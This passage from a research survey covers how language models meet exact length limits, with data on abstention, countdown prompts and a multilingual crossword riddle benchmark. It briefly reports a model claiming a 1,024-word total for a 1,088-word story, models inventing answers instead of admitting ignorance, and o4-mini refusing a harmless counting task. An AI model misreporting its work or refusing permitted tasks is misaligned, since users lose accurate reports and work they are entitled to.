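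The benchmark's completion score counts any non-empty answer as complete, so it doesn't measure any of this. R1 scored 100% for completion on cryptograms but decoded only 4% of them without an error. QwQ's completion score was 47%, partly because it left so many replies unfinished. A model that always guesses scores higher on this measure than one that leaves blanks.

### Would permission to leave a blank help?

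A prompt could tell the model to leave a space empty if it finds no word that fits, but none of these studies tried this. Leng and colleagues instead ordered models to "Always provide a complete solution for all clues". In *The Shared Word* (2026), a set of Dutch word puzzles, the human solver left a line empty when no answer seemed good enough, while the models did so only when they ran out of tokens.

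The closest test uses multiple-choice mathematics. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from each question and let models choose a remaining option or answer ABSTAIN. A correct choice earned four points, a wrong one lost one, and abstaining scored zero. They compared giving models only the scoring rule, adding a general instruction about uncertainty, and telling them to abstain if no option was valid. The table shows how often models still chose a wrong option on questions they had answered correctly every time when the correct option was present.

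| Model | Scoring rule only | Uncertainty instruction | Told that no option may be valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Telling the models explicitly that there might be no valid option lowered the rate for all six in the comparison by 8 to 30 points, but never to zero. The uncertainty instruction had no consistent effect. With the explicit instruction, GPT-5-mini still chose a wrong option on 42% of questions from other subjects.

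The size of the penalty hardly mattered. GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong choices was 13.1% with the smallest penalty and 13.2% with the largest. A solver trying to score well should abstain more often as the penalty grows. If a right choice earns four points, a wrong one loses one, and abstaining scores zero, choosing is better on average only when the chance of being right is above 1/5. That threshold is 1/9 with a half-point penalty and 1/3 with a two-point penalty. Either GPT-5-mini was confident in those wrong options or it didn't weigh the penalty.

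These results probably apply only partly to crosswords. A multiple-choice question lists every candidate, so a model can rule them all out. A crossword solver can seldom be sure that no other word exists, and a properly set clue always has an answer, so a model that fails to find a word can honestly say so but would be wrong to say that no word fits. Reasoning models have made this mistake. One radio puzzle asks for a square of letters that spells six-letter words in both directions, and o1 said no such square was possible, although the puzzle has a solution.

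Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, measured separately how often models solve problems and how often they recognize impossible ones. They used 899 puzzles and mathematics problems, about half of them impossible. Gemini 3 solved 97% of the solvable ones and recognized 84% of the impossible ones. On competition mathematics, it solved 95% of the solvable problems but recognized only 21% of those with a hidden contradiction.

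They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for solving a problem, for identifying an impossible one, and for reporting that a problem was too hard for it. The model lost half a point for calling a solvable problem impossible. The share of impossible problems it identified rose from 39% to 88%, and its accuracy on solvable ones rose from 43% to 69%. In versions trained without impossible problems, the same penalty led the model to stop refusing altogether. Permitting blanks in the prompt may therefore have little effect on a model that has learned in training to always answer.

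## Writing out a running count to reach an exact number of words

Only about half of the short answers that Zhan and colleagues collected with the plainest instruction had the right number of words. An exact word count should be easier to meet than an exact letter count, because a sentence can usually gain or lose a word and keep its meaning, whereas a crossword answer of the wrong length has to be replaced with a different word.

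### Sixteen words and thirty-two

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on limits from 16 to 8,192 words, in tasks such as answering questions and expanding stories. Half of the tasks were in Chinese, where they counted characters instead of words. They measured each miss as a length deviation:

deviation = (length produced − length requested) / length requested.

Seven words for a six-word limit is a deviation of 17%. Each reply also received a score from 0 to 100. With an exact limit, a reply too long by a fraction d scores 100 × e^(−2d), and one too short by d scores 100 × e^(−5d), because a user can cut extra words more easily than supply missing ones. At a limit of 16 words, one word too many scores 88 and one word too few scores 73, although a form that accepts only 16 words would reject both.

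The deviations in the table are averages that ignore whether a reply was too long or too short.

| Model | Score, 16 words | Deviation, 16 words | Score, 32 words | Deviation, 32 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 1% | 93.5 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 17% | 76.1 | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.0 | 14% | 67.8 | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.5 | 91% | 53.0 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 58.0 | 131% | 61.0 | 51% |
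| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 146% | 47.4 | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4 | 193% | 32.1 | 126% |

Claude's average score was 58, although a reply with its average excess of 131% would score only 7. Many of its replies were therefore close to the limit, and some were far too long. Replies in Chinese account for much of the excess. Without extended thinking, Claude's replies at the 16-word limit were on average 41% too long in English and 109% too long in Chinese.

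In its working for one 16-word task, a story about a trip to the beach, Claude wrote a sentence, numbered its words from 1 to 16, and then tried for a better version. Two attempts came to 15 words, so it added to the sentence and numbered the words again until it reached 16. The working was 466 words long. On a 1,024-word version of the task, Claude counted sentence by sentence and said the total was exactly 1,024, but the story it submitted had 1,088 words.

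### A countdown beside the words

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, moved the numbering into the reply. Their prompt states the limit and then adds a fixed set of rules. The model must count down by one from the target to 1, writing each number in angle brackets followed by one word. After the word for 1, it writes `<0>` and stops. Two markers may never appear side by side. The prompt also includes a correct five-word example and some typical mistakes, such as stopping early or ending with a string of markers without words.

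Asked who Jules Verne was, with a limit of six words, a model following these rules might write:

`<6>French <5>author <4>of <3>early <2>science <1>fiction. <0>`

Deleting the markers leaves "French author of early science fiction." Xie and Lee removed the markers before measuring anything. A user who needs clean text has to do the same, by hand or with a few lines of code.

The method can work because the model no longer has to keep a total internally. It writes `<4>`, a word, then `<3>`, whatever the sentence is about, and stops at `<0>`. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and writing down an intermediate result makes it available to every later step. The countdown also shows how many words remain, which may help the model end the sentence in time. Xie and Lee did not compare the countdown with a count that goes up, so how much this helps is unknown.

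They put a marker beside every word, rather than every fifth or tenth, because models had miscounted longer sentences in a test. Eleven models had to state the length of sentences of one to ten words. Accuracy was at least 95% for one or two words and below 20% for ten. But the question was about the number of "tokens", which a model could reasonably take to mean pieces of words, so the test probably understates how well models count words. The *LIFEBench* experiments support the choice more directly. When Zhang and colleagues told models to insert a marker after every 100 words, most kept close to that spacing on shorter texts, but on longer ones Qwen 2.5 7B left gaps ranging from 50 to 800 words.

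### How often the countdown reached the exact length

Xie and Lee had models summarize news articles in the same number of words as a reference summary (about 21 on average), in 50 words, and in 120 words. Each cell gives the share of summaries with exactly the right length, first with a plain instruction and then with the countdown.

| Model | About 21 words | 50 words | 120 words |
|---|---|---|---|
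| GPT-4.1 | 30% → 96% | 18% → 86% | 10% → 82% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17% → 74% | 8% → 42% | 6% → 32% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 25% → 86% | 9% → 65% | 6% → 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7% → 96% | 5% → 91% | 3% → 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7% → 96% | 5% → 91% | 0% → 52% |

Xie and Lee also print a shorter set of results for the 21-word summaries, which doesn't match this one. In it, GPT-4.1 scores 72% without the countdown instead of 30%. Every model does better with the countdown in both sets, but the size of the gain at this length is uncertain. Xie and Lee also planned to test a five-word limit but report no results for it. On the *LIFEBench* tasks, GPT-4.1 reached the exact length in 89% of replies at the shortest limit, 16 words.

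When the models could write about anything, at lengths from 1 to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1's share of exact-length answers rose from 1.9% to 94.2%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.7% to 86.8%. GPT-4.1 did better on free text of up to 1,000 words than on 50-word summaries. A summary has to convey particular facts, which leaves the model less freedom to choose words that fit the count.

When the countdown failed, the output was sometimes far too long. With it, 91% of Qwen3 4B's 50-word summaries were exact, but the average error rose from 7 words with a plain instruction to 109, so the 9% that missed must have been off by about 1,200 words on average. On the *LIFEBench* tasks, by contrast, Xie and Lee found that 87% of the countdown's failures were one unit short, because the model had run a marker together with its word.

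OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did badly with the markers. In English free text, it reached the exact length more often with them (51% of replies rather than 42%), but its average error grew from 34 words to 347. It sometimes refused the task or stopped after the first few markers. Xie and Lee suspect that the countdown resembles a request to reveal the model's hidden reasoning, which o4-mini's safeguards block.

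### What the exact length costs

The countdown had mixed effects on the quality of longer answers. Another model graded replies out of ten on a varied set of questions with exact word limits, mostly far above 16 words. GPT-4.1's grade fell from 4.8 to 4.1, GPT-4o's stayed at 5.2, and the three Qwen3 models' grades rose. The share of GPT-4.1's replies with the exact length rose from 9.7% to 74.9% in the results tables, although the paper's text gives 96.3%.

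When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft first and then rewrote it with the countdown in the same reply, its grade rose to 5.3, higher than with the plain instruction, but the share of exact replies fell to 66.9%. With the countdown alone, the model has to commit to each word as it goes, so a draft presumably helps by settling the content beforehand.

The countdown harmed summaries more in the small models. Xie and Lee compared each summary with one written by a person, using ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording. With the countdown, the score fell from 0.188 to 0.179 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.174 to 0.122 for Qwen3 4B. The drop for Qwen3 4B contradicts their conclusion that the countdown changed the score by no more than 0.02.

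They don't measure how many tokens the markers add. If a marker takes about three tokens and a word slightly more than one, a marked-up reply is three or four times as long as a plain one. For six words the increase is trivial, and the rules, at nearly 200 words, add more tokens than the markers do.

A later test by other researchers, in *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from the countdown. It set limits of 32 to 1,024 tokens instead of words and adapted the countdown to match. On the same 100-point scale as *LIFEBench*, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 28.8 with the countdown and 30.9 with a plain instruction, and its average deviation was 141% against 71%. The change of unit may explain this. A marker beside each word counts words, and a word can be one token or several, so the markers no longer give the total being scored. The model's age may also explain it,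 since Qwen 2.5 7B is older than most of the models Xie and Lee used, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

### Length requested, produced and estimated

A simpler prompt would ask the model to say how many words it has written and correct the reply if that isn't the number requested. This works only if the model's count is accurate. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the requested length, the actual length, and the model's own estimate. Three small open models summarized US government reports in 100 to 400 tokens. The researchers then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how long it was.

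The estimates got worse as the summaries got longer, and so did the models' control over length. Llama 3.1 8B was much better at estimating word counts than token counts, and it also kept to word limits better. Xiao and colleagues take these results as a sign that models miss their limits because they can't track their output. But the two abilities may just vary together, since a long text is harder both to count and to control.

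*LIFEBench* asked models to state the word count at the end of each reply, for limits of 128 words and up. The reported counts were closer to the requested length than the actual counts were. One model, GLM-4 9B, repeated the number in the instruction even when its reply had a different length. Asking for a word count in the same reply is therefore a poor check, because the model can copy the target.

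Xiao and colleagues have a program do the counting. Whenever the model finishes a sentence, the program pauses it, counts the text so far, inserts a note such as `<used_tokens=57>`, and lets it continue. The prompt explains what the note means. On the government reports, the share of Qwen3 8B's summaries within 10 words of the target rose from 6% to 48%, and the share with exactly the requested number of sentences rose from 36% to 79%. Quality ratings for the word-limited summaries barely changed (4.95 to 4.93 out of 5).

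A user can't apply this method through the prompt alone. The prompt only explains the notes, and outside code has to interrupt the model to insert the numbers. If the model wrote the numbers itself, they would be its own estimates. The method also doesn't help with a six-word answer, because the sentence ends before the first note arrives.

Inserting the notes more often could help with short answers but may spoil the writing. Xiao and colleagues also tested their own version of Markergen, an earlier method that places counts inside sentences. With word limits, it brought 55% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries within 10 words of the target, compared with 43% for notes between sentences, but the quality rating fell from 4.8 to 3.5. Xie and Lee's countdown interrupts the text even more often, but it does not seem to have harmed the writing of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, as much.

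In the token-based test on Qwen 2.5 7B, notes between sentences raised the score to 66.6 when the program could start the model up to eight times. With only two starts, the score was 30.4, no better than with a plain instruction. Generating eight replies and keeping the one closest to the limit scored 58.1, though that means writing eight full replies instead of one in pieces.

### Training a model to count and to act on the count

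Zhang and colleagues found in *LARFT* that teaching small models to count their own words hardly changed how well the models kept to a limit, and call this the "cognition-action gap". They think models lack both a sense of length and the habit of acting on it, so training has to supply both.

Their method trains the two together. The model answers a request with a limit of c words, and a program counts the L words in the reply and gives a reward of

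R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c).

With a six-word limit, a reply of six words scores 1, seven words scores 0.83, and twelve or more scores 0. Training then reuses the same replies as counting exercises. A 70-word reply to a request for 50 words is the wrong length, but it still makes a good exercise because the program has the correct count, 70. The counting exercises have the most weight at the start of training, and their weight falls to zero by the end.

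On *LIFEBench*, this raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 53.8 to 80.6, compared with 70.9 for the rewards alone. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 43.9 to 77.5, compared with 67.4 for the rewards alone. Training in counting first and adding the rewards afterwards scored about three points lower on average than training both at once, perhaps because the models lost some of their ability to count during the second stage.

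These scores show that the replies came closer to the limit, but not how often they met it. On a separate test with short limits, Qwen 2.5 7B's average error fell from 24 words to 7, which is still too large for a form that demands exactly ten words. The reward may be partly responsible, because a reply that narrowly misses the limit earns almost as much as one that meets it. The average loss of general ability was marginal, as Zhang and colleagues say, but Llama 3.1 8B's score on school math problems dropped from 82.5% to 74.5%.

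Practice in counting does little by itself, but writing out a count helps a lot, probably because the model doesn't have to decide what to do with the number. Under the countdown's rules, it writes one more word for each marker and ends the reply at the last one. This requires no training and works in any model that can follow the rules.

The *Length Value Model* is a second model, trained to predict how much text is still to come, that steers the model writing the text. At each step it evaluates up to 15 possible next tokens and picks the one whose predicted remaining length best matches the length still available. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score on the token-based test from 30.9 to 64.8 in a single pass. The method is close to the general mechanism that Gurnee and colleagues looked for inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and did not find. It requires access to the writing model's candidate tokens,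 which a chat window doesn't give.

### Counting the letters of a single word

Models can also write a countdown of characters, which works for some of them but is much less dependable than counting words. In Xie and Lee's Chinese tests, which paired each marker with one character, Qwen3 8B's share of exact-length answers rose from 0.5% to 78% on free text of up to 1,000 characters. GPT-4.1 rose from 1.8% to 54%, well below its 94% for English words. DeepSeek-V3 stayed at about 1%, and o4-mini fell from 72% to 18%.

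Applied to a crossword answer, the same format would put a marker beside each letter. Suppose the answer is PROFESSOR and the model starts on LECTURER:

`<9>L<8>E<7>C<6>T<5>U<4>R<3>E<2>R<1>`

After the model writes LECTURER, one of the nine countdown markers is left without a letter. If it were counting words in a sentence, it could fill the spare place with another adjective. Here it can only break the rules or add an S, and LECTURERS has the required nine letters but is still the wrong answer. The countdown shows the problem only after the model has written eight letters, when only a different word would help.

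The count would have to come earlier, while the model is still choosing an answer. The prompt could ask for several candidates, have the model spell out and number the letters of each, and allow an answer only after one of them fits. The counting is feasible. Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o got every word length right when it reasoned first, and Xie and Lee cite earlier work in which feeding a model single letters and having it count step by step raised letter-counting accuracy from below 10% to between 90% and 98%. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) also cites studies in which models got letter tasks right by reasoning before they answered, although tokens hide the letters. But in these experiments, the model was given the word to count. No published study seems to compare a letter-numbering prompt with a plain one on clues where the model has to find the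 word.

Better access to letters may not be enough either. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) built each token's spelling into a small model's embeddings. The model got 14.8 points better at counting how often a letter occurs in a word and 5.9 points better at naming the letter in a given position, but it did not get better at writing words backwards. It could use the letters to answer questions about a word but not to produce a new string, as an anagram or a reversal clue requires.

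## Lengths and letter hints for riddles in 42 languages

Most experiments with lengths and revealed letters changed more than one thing at a time. Saha and colleagues' first hint, for instance, seems to have added a row of underscores along with the letters. The most controlled comparison so far is *CulturalCrosswords*, which Saxton-Knight and colleagues published in November 2026. They tested each set of clues with five different prompts on each of 11 recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

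The clues are riddles from *CulturalRiddles*, a collection that 167 volunteers wrote in their own languages about their own cultures. In one German riddle, the solver has to give the "name of the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the date is 9 November, the day of several turning points in German history. The answer is SCHICKSALSTAG, or "day of fate".

Native speakers graded many of the models' replies in that study, and they also accepted "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" (the Germans' day of fate), which an exact-match program would reject. Across the study, exact match missed about 47% of the replies ultimately counted as correct. These riddles are therefore a good test of what a stated length does. A length of 13 letters rules out the longer phrase but doesn't supply the knowledge of German history needed to solve the riddle.

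### Five prompts for the same clues

Saxton-Knight and colleagues built 53 crosswords, each for one language in one country, such as English in Canada. Each puzzle has 72 to 100 riddles, and each prompt contained all the riddles from one puzzle.

| Prompt | Information besides the riddles | Required reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | list of answers |
| Lengths | length of each answer | list of answers |
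| Hints | lengths and some correct letters | list of answers |
| Crossword, list | lengths, blank grid, position of each answer | list of answers |
| Crossword, grid | blank grid, starting square and direction of each answer | completed grid |

The lengths count "units", where a unit is whatever fills one square of the grid. In English, that is a letter. For an answer of ℓ units, the number of revealed units was

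h = ⌊ℓ / 4⌋,

which is a quarter of the length, rounded down. A seven-letter answer had one letter revealed, while Saha and colleagues' 25% level would have revealed two. The 369 answers with fewer than four units had none. Over all the puzzles, the prompts revealed 20.9% of the units.

For the answer VERNE, the prompt would give a length of 5 and one letter with its position, such as R in position 3. The prompt had no letter template, so the model didn't have to count asterisks or underscores. A program chose the positions once, and every model saw the same letters.

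The prompt with lengths gave the required number of units for each clue and added "Match this length." The prompt with hints stated that every supplied letter was correct and that the answer had to match them all. All the models ran with high reasoning effort and without web search or code execution.

The table gives the share of answers that matched the reference, averaged over the 53 puzzles.

| Model | Plain | Lengths | Hints | Crossword, list | Crossword, grid |
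|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.7% | 81.7% | 89.0% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.2% | 80.2% | 87.4% | 88.1% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.8% | 83.1% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 76.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.1% | 70.6% | 83.5% | 67.6% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.6% | 77.8% | 86.1% | 84.1% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.9% | 66.5% | 80.3% | 75.6% | 5.4% |
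| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.9% | 76.6% | 85.2% | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.3% | 57.0% | 61.9% | 56.5% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.4% | 65.8% | 75.3% | 58.8% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.5% | 35.5% | 39.4% | 24.9% | 0.0% |

Every model scored higher when given the answer's length, and higher still with letter hints. The best score was 60.7% with the plain prompt, 83.1% with lengths and 90.0% with hints. The average over the 11 models rose from 53.2% to 70.1% and then to 78.5%. Judging by these figures alone, stating the length seems to help models a great deal in solving riddles.

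### Coca-Cola and Coke

GPT-5.5 changed its answer from COCACOLA to COKE when the prompt included the length. This counted as a gain under exact match, although both answers named the right drink.

To find out how common this was, Saxton-Knight and colleagues collected alternative answers that native speakers had already accepted in *CulturalRiddles*. They found 1,890 alternatives for 962 of the clues, in 30 languages. They scored every list of answers to these clues twice, first against the reference answer alone and then with credit for the alternatives too. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of information added.

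| Information added | Reference only | Alternatives also count |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths, added to the plain prompt | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| Hints, added to lengths | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Crossword structure, added to lengths | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Lengths raised the first score by 22.8 points and the second by only 8.4. Every reply that earns credit on the second score is either the reference or a listed alternative. The difference of 14.4 points is therefore the net fall in the share of replies that gave a listed alternative. Different changes affect the two scores in different ways:

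| Answer without the length | Answer with the length | Reference only | Alternatives also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed alternative (COCACOLA) | Reference (COKE) | gain | no change |
| Wrong answer | Reference | gain | gain |
| Valid answer missing from the list | Reference | gain | gain |
| Listed alternative | Wrong answer that fits | no change | loss |

The case in the first row was common. When GPT-5.5 was given the lengths, it switched to the reference answer on 272 of the 962 clues. On 129 of those (47%), its earlier answer was a listed alternative. The share for the other models ranged from 32% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 49% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

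The change in the last row probably happened too. Across all 11 models, about 11% of replies changed from a listed alternative to the reference, but the share of listed alternatives fell by 14.4 points. So roughly 3% of replies seem to have changed from a listed alternative to an answer that matches neither the reference nor the list. This estimate is approximate because the two figures weight the puzzles differently. Some of these new answers may be valid names missing from the list, and others may be wrong answers of the right length, such as WELLS for VERNE.

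The 14.4 and 8.4 points do not cleanly separate the effect on form from the effect on meaning, because some listed alternatives mean something different from the reference. For the riddle "Slavery in the South Under Another Name", GPT-5.5 changed its answer from SHARECROPPING, which the native speakers had accepted, to JIMCROWLAWS. These are related but distinct institutions, so the length may have led the model to a new interpretation. Saxton-Knight and colleagues examined 37 of the English alternatives and classed 19 as differences in naming or wording and 11 as differences in scope. Only six might refer to something else entirely.

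The gaps in the list have the opposite effect and are probably larger. The list includes only replies that a grader had marked as a "different valid answer". Graders in *CulturalRiddles* gave that label to 8,187 replies, but they accepted another 12,636 without a label even though these did not exactly match the reference. The study's automatic judges were instructed to ignore differences in spelling, articles or added descriptive words, and many of the unlabelled replies may differ from the reference only in these ways. A stated length can settle such differences. When a model changed one of these replies to the reference, both scores went up, so some of the 8.4 points must also come from choosing between forms of the same answer.

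Three of the models also answered the original riddles one at a time, with graders who could accept other valid answers. GPT-5.5 got 76.3% right, the same as its crossword score with lengths. Claude Opus 4.7 got 66.0%, compared with 65.8% on the crosswords with lengths. The sets of riddles overlap but are not identical, so the close match is partly luck. It is still what we would expect if the lengths mostly recovered answers that a lenient grader would have accepted anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, with the highest score in the riddle study (79.4%) but only 57.0% on the crossword clues with lengths, perhaps because it performed poorly with up to 100 riddles in one prompt.

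The 962 clues also overstate how often form matters in the whole collection, since each was included because somebody had accepted another answer to it. Across all the clues, giving lengths raised agreement with the reference by 16.9 points.

Letter hints added 9.6 points when alternatives didn't count as correct and 8.4 when they did, so nearly all of the gain remained, unlike the gain from lengths. Lengths had already ruled out most of the 1,890 alternatives, since 91.7% don't fit the grid. The revealed letters rule out 90 of the remaining 156. With so few alternatives left, most of the gain from hints had to come from cases where the model had given a wrong answer, no answer, or a valid answer missing from the list. This gain doesn't mean the models understood the riddles better, because revealed letters also give away part of the answer.

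Lengths and hints together don't always determine which form of an answer the reference uses. The answer to one Canadian riddle is LASTECATHERINE, but SAINTCATHERINE has the same number of letters and agrees with every revealed letter. A model that answered SAINTCATHERINE would follow all the instructions and still not match the reference.

### How many answers fit

The scores with lengths don't show how often the models kept to those lengths. The researchers checked this separately from correctness but didn't publish the rate for the models' answers, though their figures on crossings put it within a fairly narrow range.

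The researchers could compare two crossing answers only if both were complete and of the right length. With the lengths prompt, this was the case at 81.2% of crossings, averaged over the models. At the other 18.8%, at least one answer was missing or unusable, nearly always because of its length. Counting each answer once for every crossing it has, between 9.4% (if only one answer failed at each of these crossings) and 18.8% (if both did) of answers failed, so between 81% and 91% had the right length.

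GPT-4 Turbo's length error rate on straight clues in 2024 was 16.9%, within the newer models' range of 9% to 19%. The comparison is unfair to the newer models because their range counts blanks as failures and includes Claude Opus 4.8, which got only about a third of the answers right. They also worked in many languages and answered up to 100 riddles at once. The strongest models must have done better than the average. Counting only its correct answers, at least 83.1% of Gemini 4 Argon's answers had the required length, and with hints at least 90.0% had the required length and matched the revealed letters.

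The required length rules out every listed alternative answer for 824 of the 962 clues, and the length and hints together rule out every one for 903. The score that credits alternatives ignores both constraints and would still accept COCACOLA where the prompt asked for four letters, so it measures whether the model knew the answer, not whether it followed the limit.

The prompts also told the model to leave the answer blank if it couldn't give one, and to use question marks for letters it didn't know. Every version of the prompt included these instructions, so their effect is unknown. The riddle study suggests that it may be small. Its prompt told models to write "I don't know" rather than invent an answer, but only 0.8% of the replies scored by rules or by people did so, and no model went above 4%. Made-up or irrelevant answers accounted for 24%.

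### Letters from crossing answers

In the two crossword conditions, a model had to work out the crossing letters itself. One Japanese riddle asks what large painting covers the wall of a bathhouse. Both *fu-ji-sa-n* (Mount Fuji) and *pe-n-ki-e* (a painted mural) take up four squares in katakana, a Japanese script in which each symbol stands for a sound, so the length doesn't rule out either one. The answer that crosses the third square, the word for indoor school shoes, has *ki* there, so only *pe-n-ki-e* fits.

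Adding the blank grid to the lengths raised the share of crossings where the two answers matched from 61.8% to 71.5%. Among crossings where both answers had a usable length, the share rose more, from about 76% to about 96%.

Agreement with the reference rose by an average of only 2.8 points. Leng and colleagues had already found, using small grids, that answers can fit together and still be wrong. Here, though, the effect varied by model. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, gained between 6.9 and 9.1 points from the crossword structure, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 7 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost more than 10. The share of crossings with two usable answers also fell, from 81.2% to 74.8%, so some models must have left more clues blank or given more answers of the wrong length when given the grid.

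The three strongest models did slightly better with the crossword than with hints that gave a fifth of the letters from the answer key. Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.1% with the crossword and 90.0% with the hints. The puzzles have 7,236 crossings, so about 32% of the letters in the answers belong to two words. A model that solves most of the puzzle can therefore get more letters from crossings than from the hints. A weaker model gets fewer, and some of those are wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.6% with the crossword and 83.5% with the hints.

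This is the closest to a test of revealed letters without the leak, since the prompt contained no letters of the answers. But it can't show how the models used the crossings. The published replies contain the final answers, and a model could have improved by checking its candidates against each other or by working on the puzzle for longer.

### Writing the answers into the grid

In the last condition, the model had to return the completed grid instead of a list. The reply had to consist of 50 rows of 50 squares each, including the black ones. An answer counted only if it was correct and occupied the right squares. The scoring program did not shift or repair rows, so a single missing square near the start of a row could spoil every answer that passed through the rest of it.

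Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 75.6% when it listed its answers and 5.4% when it had to fill the grid. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 67.6% to 9.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 returned ordinary prose for all 53 grids and scored zero. Every one of those replies ended normally, so none was cut off for length.

Four models lost little. GPT-6 Astra went from 89.9% to 88.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 lost between 2 and 6 points. A well-formed grid did not guarantee correct answers. Claude Opus 5.5 produced a grid with the right dimensions and black squares for more puzzles than GPT-6 Astra did (44 versus 36), but GPT-6 Astra placed more answers correctly.

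The two tasks differed in more than the form of the reply. The list prompt stated every length, while the grid prompt left the model to work out the lengths from the squares. The grid task's system instructions (general directions that come before the prompt) were about crosswords, while the list tasks used instructions written for science and mathematics problems. The clues also had different labels, and the developers' services handled long replies in different ways. Any of these differences could have contributed to the drop from 75.6% to 5.4%, so nobody knows how much of it comes from placing letters in squares.

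Malformed replies that a program could detect explain only part of the drop. Gemini 3.7 Flash had 16 of these out of 53 replies. The other 37 passed the format check but must still have had very few correct answers in the correct squares. It would help to know whether those answers were wrong or just one square out of place, because a few lines of code could fix misplaced answers. For someone who wants a puzzle solved, it is more practical to ask for a list of answers and have a program fill in the grid.

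### Replies without the answers in them

Three Claude models often sent replies that described the answers but did not include all of them. Some of these replies referred to a "final answer" field that was not in the saved text. It is unclear from the records whether the models left the answers out or the software that saved the replies lost them.

Saxton-Knight and colleagues reran 322 of these tasks: 145 for Claude Opus 5.5 (more than two-thirds of its list tasks), 127 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 for Claude Fable 5.1. The new prompt kept the original text and added an instruction to write the whole list in the reply, without creating a file or pointing to answers elsewhere. The researchers chose the tasks based on whether the reply was usable, not whether its answers were right.

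The reruns made a large difference:

| Claude Fable 5.1 | Plain | Lengths | Hints | Crossword, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 46.6% | 65.4% | 73.4% | 61.2% |
| With 50 reruns | 54.6% | 77.8% | 86.1% | 84.1% |

The crossword structure seemed to lower Claude Fable 5.1's score by 4.2 points with the original replies and raise it by 6.3 with the reruns. Neither these figures nor the ranking of the models is reliable, because the original scores count answers that may have been lost as wrong, and the reruns gave three models clearer instructions and a second attempt that the other eight did not get.

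The estimated average effect of the crossword structure also depended on the reruns. *CulturalRiddles* had reported an earlier analysis of the same experiment, using the replies as first saved. Crossword structure raised agreement with the reference by 1.6 points in that analysis (95% interval −0.3 to 3.7), so the true effect could have been zero. With the reruns, the estimate is 2.8 points (1.3 to 4.3). The eight models that needed no reruns gained about 3 points on average, which makes a small positive effect plausible.

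The result on lengths is much more robust. Among the eight models without reruns, giving lengths added 21.1 points when only the reference answer counted as correct and 7.4 points when alternatives also counted. The contrast is nearly the same for all 11 models.

Each model answered each prompt only once, apart from the retries. A model may write COCACOLA on one run and COKE on the next with the same prompt, so some of GPT-5.5's 129 changes of form could have happened anyway. The average gains subtract changes in the opposite direction, which should remove most of this noise, but the counts of individual changes still include it. Giving each model the plain prompt twice would have shown how often its answers change by themselves.

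### What a length means in other scripts

The answers in 32 of the puzzles use alphabets, and those in nine use abjads, scripts such as Arabic that write mainly the consonants. Eleven use abugidas, in which a consonant and its vowel mark form one unit, and one puzzle is in Japanese katakana. The length of an answer in an abugida is the number of these units. The Tamil syllable *ki*, for example, takes up one square in a crossword, but a computer stores it as two characters, a consonant and a vowel sign. *grapheme-kit* (2026) notes that tokenizers often split such units in Tamil and Sinhala. A model's tokens in these languages may therefore be smaller than the units it has to count, whereas an English token usually contains several whole letters.

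Each prompt included spelling rules for its language and explained what filled one square. In the three larger script groups, average scores rose when the prompt gave the answer's length and rose again when it added letter hints, so stating the length also helped outside the Latin alphabet. The study can't show whether models count better in one script than in another, because the puzzles in different scripts also differ in their riddles, the length of their answers and the cultures they are about.

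Scores for Japanese were unusually high, at 88.4% with the plain prompt and 97.7% with hints. Short katakana answers may have made the puzzle easier, but one puzzle is too little evidence for a conclusion about the script. The researchers left out five varieties of Chinese because they could not build well-connected grids for them, and Thai and Kannada because they had no method for dividing the words into units.

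They also tested whether the number of clues, the average answer length and the density of crossings could predict which puzzles gained most from the crossword structure. The three factors together explained about 3% of the variation. Puzzles with long answers nearly always had sparse crossings, so the analysis could hardly have separated the effects of the two.

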